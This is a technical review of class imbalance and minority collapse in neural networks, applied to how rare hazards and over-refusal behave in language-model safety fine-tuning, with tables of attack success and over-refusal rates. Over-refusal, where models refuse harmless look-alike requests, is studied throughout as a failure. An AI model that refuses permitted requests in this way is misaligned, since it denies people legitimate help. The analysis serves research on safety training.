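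| Model | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40.3% | 25.4% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 14.8% | 18.1% | 17.1% |

Only Llama improved substantially on both safety and over-refusal, while Qwen barely changed. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless requests, though far fewer than with CB, an earlier defense that also alters representations. CB reduced the success rate of attacks on Mistral to 9.3 percent but raised over-refusal to 37.5 percent.

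### Whether this is minority collapse

In over-refusal, the model confuses harmless requests with the harmful ones they resemble. This doesn't fit the definition of minority collapse, in which rare classes merge with one another, and the group sizes don't match what the theory assumes either.

Lu and colleagues trained on 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal, and Kim and Kim trained on four. Although refusals were the minority in both datasets, the models also refused requests outside the group they were trained to refuse. Neither dataset deliberately included acceptable requests that resembled the refused ones, so the models had few or no examples showing where refusal should stop. More training on the same data wouldn't provide those examples.

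Chen and colleagues used 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes, so the larger groups were only twice the size of the smallest. They also used no weight decay, and without such a penalty the theory predicts no merging at any finite ratio. However, the overlap they found after layer 13 was already present in Llama-2-7B-Chat before this fine-tuning. The proportions in that model's original safety data aren't known, so imbalance there may have contributed. Even so, a probe could still distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.68, which shows that they hadn't merged.

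Experiments support sameness more strongly than frequency as a cause. Kim and Kim changed the rate of false refusals without changing the number of examples, and Chen and colleagues concentrated the gradients of 200 ordinary prompts by changing only the replies. Frequency also matters, at least when there are few look-alikes. Ordinary fine-tuning with 100 look-alikes in the data raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Llama answered from 26.5 to 66.0 percent. None of these experiments varied the number of look-alikes and the variety of refusals independently, so we don't know which effect is larger or by how much.

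*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives another reason to doubt complete merging. It reports that a single direction can describe refusals of harmful requests across tasks, whereas the directions for over-refusals vary by task and span more dimensions. Removing the shared direction damaged refusal of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusal, and a correction tailored to each task was considerably more precise.

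## Reweighting, oversampling and adjusted losses

A developer can give rare classes more weight in training by scaling up the loss on their examples, showing those examples more often, changing how the loss treats the scores, or fixing the classifier vectors in advance. In image classifiers, where the evidence is clearest, several of these methods keep the classifier vectors of rare classes apart, but they improve accuracy on new examples much less reliably.

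### What a weight does to the merging threshold

Without weights, rare classes stay apart in Hong and Ling's model if √n_B/N > λ_Z. Their derivation extends to weighted losses, although neither they nor Fang and colleagues give the resulting formula. Suppose training multiplies the loss on every rare example by w and divides the total by the sum of all the weights,

N′ = K_A n_A + w K_B n_B,

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of common and rare classes. Separating two merged rare classes by a small amount δ now reduces the average loss by 2wn_Bδ/N′. It still adds λ_Z · 2δ√n_B to the penalty, because the weight doesn't change the number of feature vectors. The rare classes therefore stay apart if

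w√n_B / N′ > λ_Z.

The common classes, which have a weight of 1, keep distinct representations if √n_A/N′ > λ_Z. The table gives both thresholds for the pharmacy data, which has two classes of 5,000 messages and two of 50.

| Weight on emergencies | λ_Z at which emergencies merge | λ_Z at which common classes merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0070 |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0354 | 0.0035 |
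| 1,000 | 0.0643 | 0.0006 |

When λ_Z is 0.001, the representations of the two kinds of emergency merge without reweighting. A weight of 1.5 is enough to separate them, but a weight of 1,000 merges the representations of opening hours and prescriptions instead.

The two thresholds are equal when w is 10, the square root of the imbalance ratio. Fang and colleagues proved that in the Layer-Peeled Model, showing each rare example w times has the same effect as having w times as many rare examples. The classes therefore become fully symmetric only when w equals the ratio itself, which is 100 here. The results differ because the models penalize feature vectors differently, and small classes incur less of the penalty in Hong and Ling's version. Ordinary weight decay matches neither model exactly, and a developer can't determine which weight to use from either one.

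### Oversampling at a ratio of 1,000

Fang and colleagues tested oversampling on their FashionMNIST networks, which they trained on 6,000 images from each common class and six from each rare one. They showed each rare image 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times per pass. The table compares accuracy on new images from the rare classes without oversampling and at the best of the four rates.

| Network | Common classes | Rare classes | Without oversampling | Best rate |
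|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 7 | 15.29% | 41.13% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 5 | 20.30% | 57.22% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 3 | 17.00% | 30.50% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 7 | 30.66% | 37.86% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 5 | 34.26% | 53.46% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 3 | 5.53% | 8.13% |

The gains from oversampling range from less than 3 points to 37. Even with oversampling, ResNet18 with seven common classes did worse on the rare classes than random guessing. The gains are somewhat inflated because Fang and colleagues chose the oversampling rate with the best test accuracy. One of the four rates was no oversampling, so the reported result could not be worse than the result without it.

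The common classes do not seem to have lost accuracy. For VGG11 with five common classes, overall accuracy rose from 57.61 to 76.17 percent. If the same rate was best for both measures, this implies that accuracy on the common classes stayed at about 95 percent.

The angles between the rare classifier vectors widened as the oversampling rate increased. At a rate of 1,000, rare and common classes have equal weight, and the theory predicts equal angles between all the classifier vectors. But this rate never gave the best test accuracy. Copying six images a thousand times adds no new items of clothing, and a network that gives those images so much weight can fit their accidental details.

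### Choosing the weights

Large weights can do more harm than good. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared several weighting schemes on CIFAR-100-LT, a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset whose 100 classes differ in size. The table shows overall accuracy on a test set with the same number of images in each class.

| Weights | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
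|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.51% | 41.62% | 36.78% |
| Inverse of class size | 47.66% | 38.19% | 25.25% |
| Inverse square root of class size | 47.85% | 42.45% | 35.69% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.59% | 47.88% | 43.14% |

Weighting by the inverse of class size gives every class the same total weight. This improved performance slightly at a ratio of 50 but lowered it by more than 11 points at a ratio of 200, where the smallest classes have only two or three images.

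Wang and colleagues start from the desired result and work backwards to the weights. In full neural collapse, every class has the same average loss. They therefore choose each weight w_c to bring the weighted loss w_c L_c close to the average L̄ over all classes, without moving too far from a starting weight of 1. The solution is

w_c = (L̄ L_c + α) / (L_c² + α),

where α controls how strongly the weight stays near 1. They recompute it for every batch of training images, and multiply it by a second factor that favors classes appearing in fewer batches.

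The formula does the opposite of ordinary reweighting, giving less weight to classes with high losses, which are often the rare ones. If L̄ and α are both 1, a class with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.6, and a class with a loss of 0.5 gets 1.2. This brings the weighted losses closer together but doesn't directly do the same for the underlying losses. This part of the method alone raised accuracy from 41.6 to 46.7 percent at a ratio of 100, while the second factor alone raised it to 45.4 percent. These gains probably don't come simply from giving rare classes more influence.

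It also brought the classifier vectors and class means closer to the symmetric arrangement on CIFAR-100-LT. On ImageNet-LT, it raised overall accuracy from 44.1 to 46.4 percent, but accuracy on classes with few images was only 8.3 percent. Kang and colleagues reached about 30 percent on such classes by rescaling the final layer, though with a different training setup.

### Why weights lose their effect

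Weights can also lose their effect if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

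On average, 82 percent of the 17 models trained with different loss weights agreed on a test image's label. Among networks trained with the same loss weights but different random starting points, 78 percent agreed. The comparison slightly favors the first group because Byrd and Lipton combined nine runs for each weighting by majority vote. Even so, the choice of loss weights seems to have mattered little.

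A small example shows why. Put a common example at −1 on a line and a rare example at +1. A classifier has slope s and places its boundary at b. Once it fits both examples well, its loss is close to

exp(−s(1 + b)) + w · exp(−s(1 − b)),

which is lowest at b = −log(w)/(2s). With a weight of 256 and a slope of 10, the boundary is at −0.28, so the rare class gets more room. With a slope of 100, it is at −0.03, almost exactly in the middle. A steeper slope always reduces the loss on data that the classifier can separate, so training keeps increasing it and the effect of the weight shrinks towards zero.

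The boundary that remains is the maximum-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. It depends on where the examples are, but not on their weights or how often they are repeated.

Weight decay stops the slope from growing without limit, so it preserves some of the weight's effect, as Byrd and Lipton found in their networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't limit the slope and didn't preserve the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales activations between layers, preserved some of it in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Fang and colleagues used both weight decay and batch normalization, which may be why oversampling still helped after 350 passes.

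This also fits the threshold calculation. Weights can prevent merging when vector length is penalized. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that merging does not occur without this penalty, so weights are not needed to prevent it.

Removing examples has a lasting effect because it changes which examples are nearest the decision boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed most of the images of one class, the network favored the other class, and weighting the loss didn't correct this. They suggest removing examples of the common class as an alternative to weighting when there is plenty of data.

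Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a formal version of this result. For a linear classifier on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the maximum margin, M limits how large or small the weights can be, and D measures how far the weights are from emphasizing the examples nearest the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so their influence disappears as t grows. But log t grows so slowly that going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

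They also proved that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, a neural network that can separate its data reaches the same margin with any bounded weights on the examples. If a linear classifier can't separate its data, however, the example weights permanently shift its boundary.

A short training run can therefore end while the loss weights still affect the model. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but the models with the strongest weighting took more than 100 to settle.

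### Losses that change the scores

Other methods change the scores inside the loss. If z_k is the score for class k and y is the correct class, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is log Σₖ exp(z_k − z_y). Three variants are:

- Logit adjustment: log Σₖ exp((z_k + τ log n_k) − (z_y + τ log n_y))
- Margin adjustment: log Σₖ exp(δ_y(z_k − z_y))
- Class-dependent temperature: log Σₖ exp(δ_k z_k − δ_y z_y)

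Logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's score during training, with larger constants for more common classes. With τ = 1 in the pharmacy example, an overdose message's overdose score has to exceed its prescription score by an extra log 100, or 4.6, to get the same loss as without the adjustment. A developer can instead train normally and subtract τ log n_k from the score of each class k afterwards.

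The other two losses multiply scores by a factor δ, which is larger for common classes. If δ is 10 for common classes and 1 for rare ones, under margin adjustment a rare example needs a score gap ten times as large as a common example does to produce the same loss.

This difference matters late in training. As scores grow, a fixed bonus of 4.6 becomes negligible, as does a weight, but a factor of 10 keeps the same relative effect. *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data* (Behnia, Kini and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 at an imbalance ratio of 10. Weights and logit adjustment had little effect on the relative lengths of the classifier vectors, while the two losses with factors changed them over a wide range.

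They also solved for the final arrangement in the unconstrained features model without a penalty. Δ is the factor for common classes divided by the factor for rare ones. With margin adjustment, the classifier vectors take the arrangement that ordinary cross-entropy would give at an imbalance ratio of R/Δ². When Δ = √R, this ratio is 1 and the vectors are evenly spread. The table applies their formulas to ten classes, half of them rare, at an imbalance ratio of 100.

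| Δ | Margin adjustment, rare pair | Margin adjustment, common pair | Class-dependent temperature, rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70° | 99° | 70° |
| 3.2 | 88° | 98° | 100° |
| 10 | 96° | 96° | 104° |
| 32 | 98° | 88° | 104° |
| 100 | 99° | 70° | 104° |

Margin adjustment crowds the common classes together instead if the factor is too large. Class-dependent temperature is less sensitive to the factor. As the imbalance ratio goes to infinity, class-dependent temperature keeps classes in either group from merging whenever Δ grows faster than about the sixth root of the ratio, while margin adjustment does so only when Δ grows as the square root.

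The trained networks followed these trends, but they converged more slowly when the factors or the imbalance were large. Some networks trained with class-dependent temperature failed to fit all their training data.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, are less favorable to class-dependent temperature. They studied linear classifiers on fixed features, with each class scattered randomly around its own mean. With three or more classes, they constructed cases where class-dependent temperature misclassifies nearly half of the examples in the worst class for any choice of temperature factors, while margin adjustment makes almost no errors. With two classes, the factors don't change the final boundary.

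In their model, logit adjustment after training does at least as well as margin adjustment when all classes are equally easy to recognize, even though it leaves every vector unchanged. Margin adjustment can do better when rare classes are easier to recognize than common ones. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment. It was more sensitive to the choice of factors, however, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the angles.

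### Symmetric vectors and test accuracy

An even spread of vectors doesn't necessarily give the best accuracy on new examples. Behnia and colleagues found that margin adjustment usually gave its best test accuracy near Δ = √R, where the vectors are symmetric, but class-dependent temperature did better overall with asymmetric vectors. When they shortened the classifier vectors of the common classes in the symmetric network, average accuracy across classes rose by 6 points, or by 3 points if they had also trained on altered copies of the images.

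Mor and Carmon's best factors don't produce an even spread in Behnia and colleagues' model either. For equally recognizable classes in high dimensions, the factor should be proportional to class size. At a class-size ratio of 100, Δ is then 100, whereas an even spread requires 10. One model fixes the features and the other lets them vary freely, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they show that the most symmetric classifier and the most accurate one can differ.

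### Fixing the classifier vectors in advance

A more direct way to prevent classifier vectors from merging is to fix them at the corners of a simplex and train only the layers below.

In the unconstrained features model, this removes the effect of imbalance completely. With N examples and fixed classifier vectors, each feature vector h separately minimizes

(1/N) · loss(h) + (λ_H/2)‖h‖².

Class size doesn't appear in this expression, so an example from a class of five gets a feature vector of the same length as one from a class of 5,000. There is also no merging threshold, because only one of the two sets of vectors now has a penalty that training can reduce.

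Real networks improve much less. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a method that fixes the classifier in this way scored 45.3 percent on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, compared with 41.6 percent for ordinary training, and 44.7 percent on ImageNet-LT, compared with 44.1. Adding a term that pushes the features towards the same symmetric arrangement raised the ImageNet-LT score to 45.3 percent, but accuracy on classes with few images was only 12.8 percent.

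A real network can't place each feature vector freely. Fixed classifier vectors give every rare class a separate target, but the lower layers still have to learn from a few images how to map new images of that class to its target.

A simplex for K classes also requires at least K − 1 dimensions. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) used a network with only 2,048 dimensions, too few for a simplex over the 8,142 species in iNaturalist 2018, so it trained the classifier vectors instead.

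### Contrastive losses

Contrastive training does without classifier vectors and compares examples directly. For an example with feature vector h_i and another example of the same class with vector h_j, the loss is

−log[exp(h_i · h_j/T) / Σ_l exp(h_i · h_l/T)],

where the sum runs over all examples and T is a temperature. Fang and colleagues proved that this loss gives the same even spread as cross-entropy when classes are equal in size. The proof doesn't extend to unequal classes, and imbalance can weaken the separation of rare classes in two ways.

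First, rare examples have little influence on the average loss, as with cross-entropy. Second, common examples can dominate the comparison for each rare one. In the pharmacy data, suppose all vectors have length 1, those for overdose and allergic-reaction messages have merged, and those for common messages are at right angles to them. With T = 1, the 50 allergic-reaction messages account for only 1.3 percent of the sum for an overdose message, so nearly all the pressure on it is to move away from common messages. With T = 0.1, they account for about half.

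A low temperature therefore restores the second kind of pressure but not the first. Contrastive training on unequal data can still leave rare classes poorly separated, and removing the classifier vectors doesn't by itself protect against minority collapse. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, two contrastive methods for unequal data scored 62 and 64 percent on the common classes of ImageNet-LT but about 31 and 30 percent on the rare ones.

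### The case for partial collapse

The methods that aim for full symmetry also try to make all the examples of a class share one feature vector. Hwang and colleagues argue that this can hurt rare classes. In their model, a new example of class c has a margin of

γ − a·s + noise,

where s is the spread of features within the class and a is the margin lost per unit of spread. The noise has variance σ² + φ(s)/n. The second part represents the error from learning a class from only n examples, and they assume that it falls as the spread increases from zero.

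Some spread then reduces the error rate if n is below

n\* = (−γφ′(0) − 2aφ(0)) / (2aσ²).

With γ = 1, a = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and φ(s) = exp(−10s), values chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 100 examples. Increasing the spread from 0 to 0.2 cuts the error rate from 3.2 to 0.4 percent for a class with five examples, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.14 percent for a class with 1,000.

Much of this conclusion is built into the assumption that spread reduces the error from having few examples. Hwang and colleagues base that assumption on earlier work on transfer learning but have not proved that trained networks behave this way.

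Their method combines fixed classifier vectors with larger margins for rare classes and a layer that selects different feature dimensions for different images. It reached 54.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, compared with 53.4 percent for the best earlier method in their table. Without the larger margins, accuracy on rare classes fell from 31.7 to 26.7 percent.

In the full version, rare classes had 1.76 times the spread of common ones, compared with 1.33 times under ordinary cross-entropy. This matches the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Hwang and colleagues measured the spread on test images, whose features may also scatter more when the network has learned a class poorly.

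A network could give its five overdose messages varied features and still separate them all from those about allergic reactions. Partial collapse is therefore compatible with preventing minority collapse, and may be a better aim than perfect symmetry when examples are scarce.

### Learning from five examples

Mor and Carmon's model separates the harm done by imbalance from the harm done by having few examples. In ordinary training, each classifier vector is roughly the sum of its own class's examples minus the average sum across all classes. If one class has five examples and another has 500, the random variation in the larger sum is about ten times as large as in the smaller one, and it swamps what the classifier has learned about the rare class.

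Suppose both classes have signal strength s, which measures how clearly the class mean stands out from the random variation, and the classifier has no constants bₖ. In very high dimensions, the chance of mistaking a rare example for a common one is

Q(s√n_B / √(1 + n_A/n_B)) with ordinary training,

Q(s / √(1/n_B + 1/n_A)) with the best margin adjustment,

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The table gives the results for s = 0.5.

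| Rare examples | Common examples | Error, ordinary training | Error, best margin adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 13% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 50% | 13% |
| 20 | 500 | 33% | 1.4% |

With the adjustment, adding common examples helps slightly instead of doing damage. But with only five rare examples, the error can't fall below 13 percent, no matter how many common examples there are or how the developer sets the factors. Fifteen more rare examples reduce it to 1.4 percent. Separated classifier vectors let a network give rare classes different labels, but they don't supply the information it needs to recognize new members of a class from five examples.

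## Rebalancing safety data for language models

In practice, developers reweight a language model's training data by choosing how many safety examples to include, which hazards they cover and how much the examples vary. A few hundred examples are often enough to make a model refuse most harmful requests, probably because it could already recognize many hazards. There is much less evidence about particular rare hazards.

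### A few hundred examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions plus 0 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply, usually a refusal. When safety examples were included, general examples outnumbered them by between 10 to 1 and 200 to 1.

Without safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts.

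These results show that a model can learn to refuse from examples that make up only 0.5 percent of its training data. They provide little evidence about minority collapse, because a model that merged its representations of twenty rare hazards into one could still refuse them all and get an equally good harmfulness score. A ratio of 200 is also well below the thousands at which rare classes merged in Fang and colleagues' image networks under ordinary weight decay.

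Bianchi and colleagues also found a sign that the models already had some of the relevant knowledge. When they reworded hateful instructions as questions about whether the model agreed with a prejudiced claim, even the model trained without safety examples answered safely, although it would write an argument for the same claim on request. The safety examples may have taught models to apply a judgment they could already make. However, rejecting a familiar prejudice is easier than recognizing an obscure chemical hazard, and the study did not break down its results by type of hazard.

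Models trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were less safe on harmful instructions than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single example to largely restore a model's refusals of harmful requests. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on 100 harmful examples until it complied with 95.2 percent of harmful requests. They then trained it for ten passes on one refusal. Compliance fell to 0.6 percent (two of the 330 test requests) when the refusal was about illegal activity, and to 16.4 percent when it was about malware.

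One refusal can't teach a model about all the hazards it doesn't mention, so the example must have restored behavior from the original safety training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gradient of a single general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient of their whole safety set. This overlap helps explain why one example was enough, but it doesn't show whether one would be enough for a hazard that the original training left out.

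### Larger amounts of safety data

Beyond the first few hundred safety examples, the effect of adding more depends on the model and the quality of the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to be comparably safe. Larger models may learn to recognize more hazards during pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show this.

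In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took versions of models with refusal removed and used DPO to train them on pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply, teaching them to prefer the safe one. Their method, Staged-Competence, starts with the easiest pairs, where the model's own reply is already closer to the safe one, and adds harder pairs over three stages. The table shows the average share of harmful replies on three safety tests for different amounts of data.

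| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,300 | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| About 6,400 | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| About 8,500 | 11.4% | 4.0% |

Halving the data made almost no difference to Llama but increased Qwen's harmful replies more than tenfold. Each figure comes from a single training run. Data quality also mattered. With ordinary DPO, Llama gave harmful replies 72.2 percent of the time after training on about 36,000 noisier pairs, compared with 23.6 percent after training on 8,500 cleaner ones.

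*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) also found that DPO improved with more data and that filtered pairs worked better than unfiltered ones.

Adding more safety data can also make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety examples into later fine-tuning on mathematics. A share of 0.1 kept the models safe, but as the share approached 0.3, Llama 3's harmfulness score on one test rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. *GR-SAP* suggests that too much added data moves the model away from its original behavior.

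*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varied the share of general data in the safety training of a small Portuguese model. The model refused every harmful test prompt when the share was 30 percent or less, and between 87.5 and 93.8 percent of them at higher shares. Each test had only 16 prompts, so the drop amounts to one or two fewer refusals and may be hard to interpret as a trend.

### How an average can hide a rare hazard

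A developer might test a model on 1,000 harmful prompts, 20 of them about a rare hazard, then retrain it with more examples of that hazard.

| Harmful prompts answered | Common hazards (980) | Rare hazard (20) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14 (1.4%) | 16 (80%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| After | 28 (2.9%) | 4 (20%) | 32 (3.2%) |

The first model fails on most prompts about the rare hazard, yet its overall failure rate is only 3 percent. The second is far safer on that hazard but looks slightly worse overall, so a developer who saw only the average might discard it. Twenty prompts are also too few for a reliable estimate, because even a model that refused all 20 could have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

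### Results by type of hazard

Kumar and colleagues give the most useful breakdown, sorting training and test prompts into twelve categories and pooling results from three models. Their main experiments used about 7,400 training pairs, so 1 percent of the training data is about 74 pairs.

| Category | Share of training data | Harmful replies, ordinary DPO | Harmful replies, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
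| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
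| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |

After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful replies to 29.7 percent of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training data, and to 16.5 percent in the others. Rarity explains only part of this difference, since illegal activity had twelve times as much data as malware but almost the same failure rate. The rank correlation between a category's share of the data and its failure rate is about −0.2. It is about −0.8 without child sexual abuse and the catch-all "other" category, so the strength of the relationship depends on which categories are included.

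The models never gave a harmful reply about child sexual abuse, although only about 66 training pairs covered it. They may have already learned to refuse these requests in earlier training, but the breakdown doesn't include failure rates from before DPO. Political campaigning and professional advice may have high failure rates partly because it is less obvious which of these requests a model should decline.

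Staged-Competence used the same pairs as ordinary DPO and reduced harmful replies about malware from 24.2 to 3.8 percent. About 155 malware pairs were therefore enough for a much lower failure rate, at least alongside the rest of the data. But the method reduced failures by about three-quarters in both the rarer and the more common categories, so it seems to improve training generally rather than fix a problem specific to rare hazards.

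*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a model that handled the style of "soft refusals" poorly. Prompts about self-harm call for these replies, and the training data had about one such prompt for every four that the model should simply answer. Making the two groups equal in size improved the style without harming other safety measures. Soft refusals were not very rare to begin with, so this result is only weak evidence about a hazard with twenty examples.

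### Hazards with no safety examples

Models can also become safer on hazards that the safety data doesn't cover. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules on harmful replies, then used safe replies to train a router that selects which modules to combine. One version of their Mistral-7B system used 200 safe replies from each of four hazard categories and nothing from 15 others. It gave safe replies to an average of 83.5 percent of prompts in the four categories and 87.3 percent in the other 15, up from about 16 and 18 percent.

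The method seems to have mattered more than the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 800 safe replies left the model about as unsafe as before.

Transfer between hazards also has limits. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four topics from the training data of a classifier that flags unsafe prompts. The classifier did about as well on three of them as it did with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2 percent. This may be because copyright violations have little in common with the hazards that remained.

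A model can also generalize refusal to harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse only requests for harmful political persuasion. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 9.5 to 84.8 percent. Unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2 to 74 percent. Much of the apparent transfer to other hazards may therefore have been indiscriminate refusal.

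They reduced this problem with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. On new pairs of this kind, refusals fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent for harmless requests, but only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent for harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also found that the choice of harmless examples matters more than their number. Adding 248 examples that matched the wording of harmful requests gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than adding about 22,000 general ones.

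Transfer from common hazards helps most when a rare hazard needs the same response. A model that learns to refuse weapons requests may also refuse an unusual weapons request, but learning this won't teach it to warn a cook about botulism in garlic oil.

### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimization, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

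minimize over the model's weights: max over groups g of L_g

A common way to do this is to give each group a weight q_g and update it after each batch in proportion to

q_g · exp(ηL_g),

where η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose a common and a rare hazard start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 1, the rare hazard's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one update.

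Worst-group training can help if the model hasn't yet learned the rare training examples. But if the model memorizes all 20 examples of a hazard, their loss falls close to zero and the method stops giving them extra weight, even if the model still fails on new prompts. A group may also have a high loss because its labels are unclear. In the breakdown by Kumar and colleagues, the worst category is "other or not clearly harmful", so worst-group training might concentrate on that category and give malware too little weight.

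*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) shows how much the choice of groups matters. Models were taught facts about housing law from texts in which the answers were a small part of each example, then tested on those facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUC of 0.63. An existing method that focuses training on the worst-performing group scored 0.53 with its standard grouping of tokens, but 0.77 when the groups separated answers, citations and other prose. Giving those same groups equal weight did about as well, at 0.75. Most of the gain therefore came from how the tokens were grouped, not from focusing on the worst group.

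Other researchers have adapted robust optimization to preference training. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses shifts in what people prefer, and *TPO* (2026) is designed to help underrepresented groups of users. None of these studies treats rare hazards as the groups to protect.

### Synthetic examples of rare cases

Unlike reweighting, synthetic generation can supply new examples. *StepSafe* (2026) used red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, to add 512 unsafe sequences of actions by AI agents, each with a harmless counterpart. The additions focused on violations that were rare in the original data. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9-fold and that of incident-response failures grew 3.2-fold, but the data still had almost no examples of environmental harm.

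Automatic generation can also lose difficult cases. López-Ávila and colleagues asked the model to write refusals for harmful prompts and kept only those that passed a check. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts, about 20 percent, had no usable refusal, and a simpler method would have dropped them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. If prompts about rare hazards fail more often, discarding failures makes those hazards even rarer in the data.

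The table compares what each remedy can plausibly repair, based on these results and the theory.

| Remedy | Missing representation | Misplaced threshold | Too little variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or upweight existing examples | May separate merged classes, but adds no information | Yes, until the weight loses its effect | No |
| Worst-group training | Same, while the rare group's loss is high | Yes, if the hazard has its own group | No |
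| Generate varied examples of the hazard | Yes, if they cover what the model lacks | Yes | Yes |
| Add harmless look-alikes | Can teach the difference from harmless requests | Yes, for over-refusal | Only for harmless requests |
| Calibrate on a few labelled examples | No | Yes | No |

### An experiment that could settle the question

Changing how many examples of a hazard a model sees also changes that hazard's share of the data. To separate the effects of number and share, researchers could fix the number of examples and vary the amount of other data. They would need at least two rare hazards to test for minority collapse.

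The hazards should be new to the model, so that it can't have learned the answers in pretraining. For example, researchers could invent four cleaning products, A, B, C and D. Mixing A with B, or C with D, releases a toxic gas. Mixing A with C, or B with D, starts a fire. The other two pairs are harmless. Each product appears equally often with each outcome, so a probe can't identify the outcome from a single product name.

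Each training run would include the same 20 examples of each group, and the researchers would vary:

- **General data.** The run has 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 general examples, which makes the imbalance ratio 100, 1,000 or 10,000.
- **Other safety data.** The run has either no other safety examples or 5,000 refusals about common hazards.
- **Replies.** The two hazards get either the same refusal or different warnings.
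- **Weight decay.** The penalty is either normal or ten times stronger.

A larger dataset also means more updates per pass, so the researchers would need one version of the experiment with equal numbers of passes and another with equal numbers of updates. A second pair of real, familiar hazards would show how much pretraining helps.

The researchers would then test each model on several hundred new prompts per group and record whether each reply was correct. One probe would separate the two hazards from each other, and another would separate both from harmless mixtures. They would train every probe on the same labelled prompts and apply it at several layers and checkpoints.

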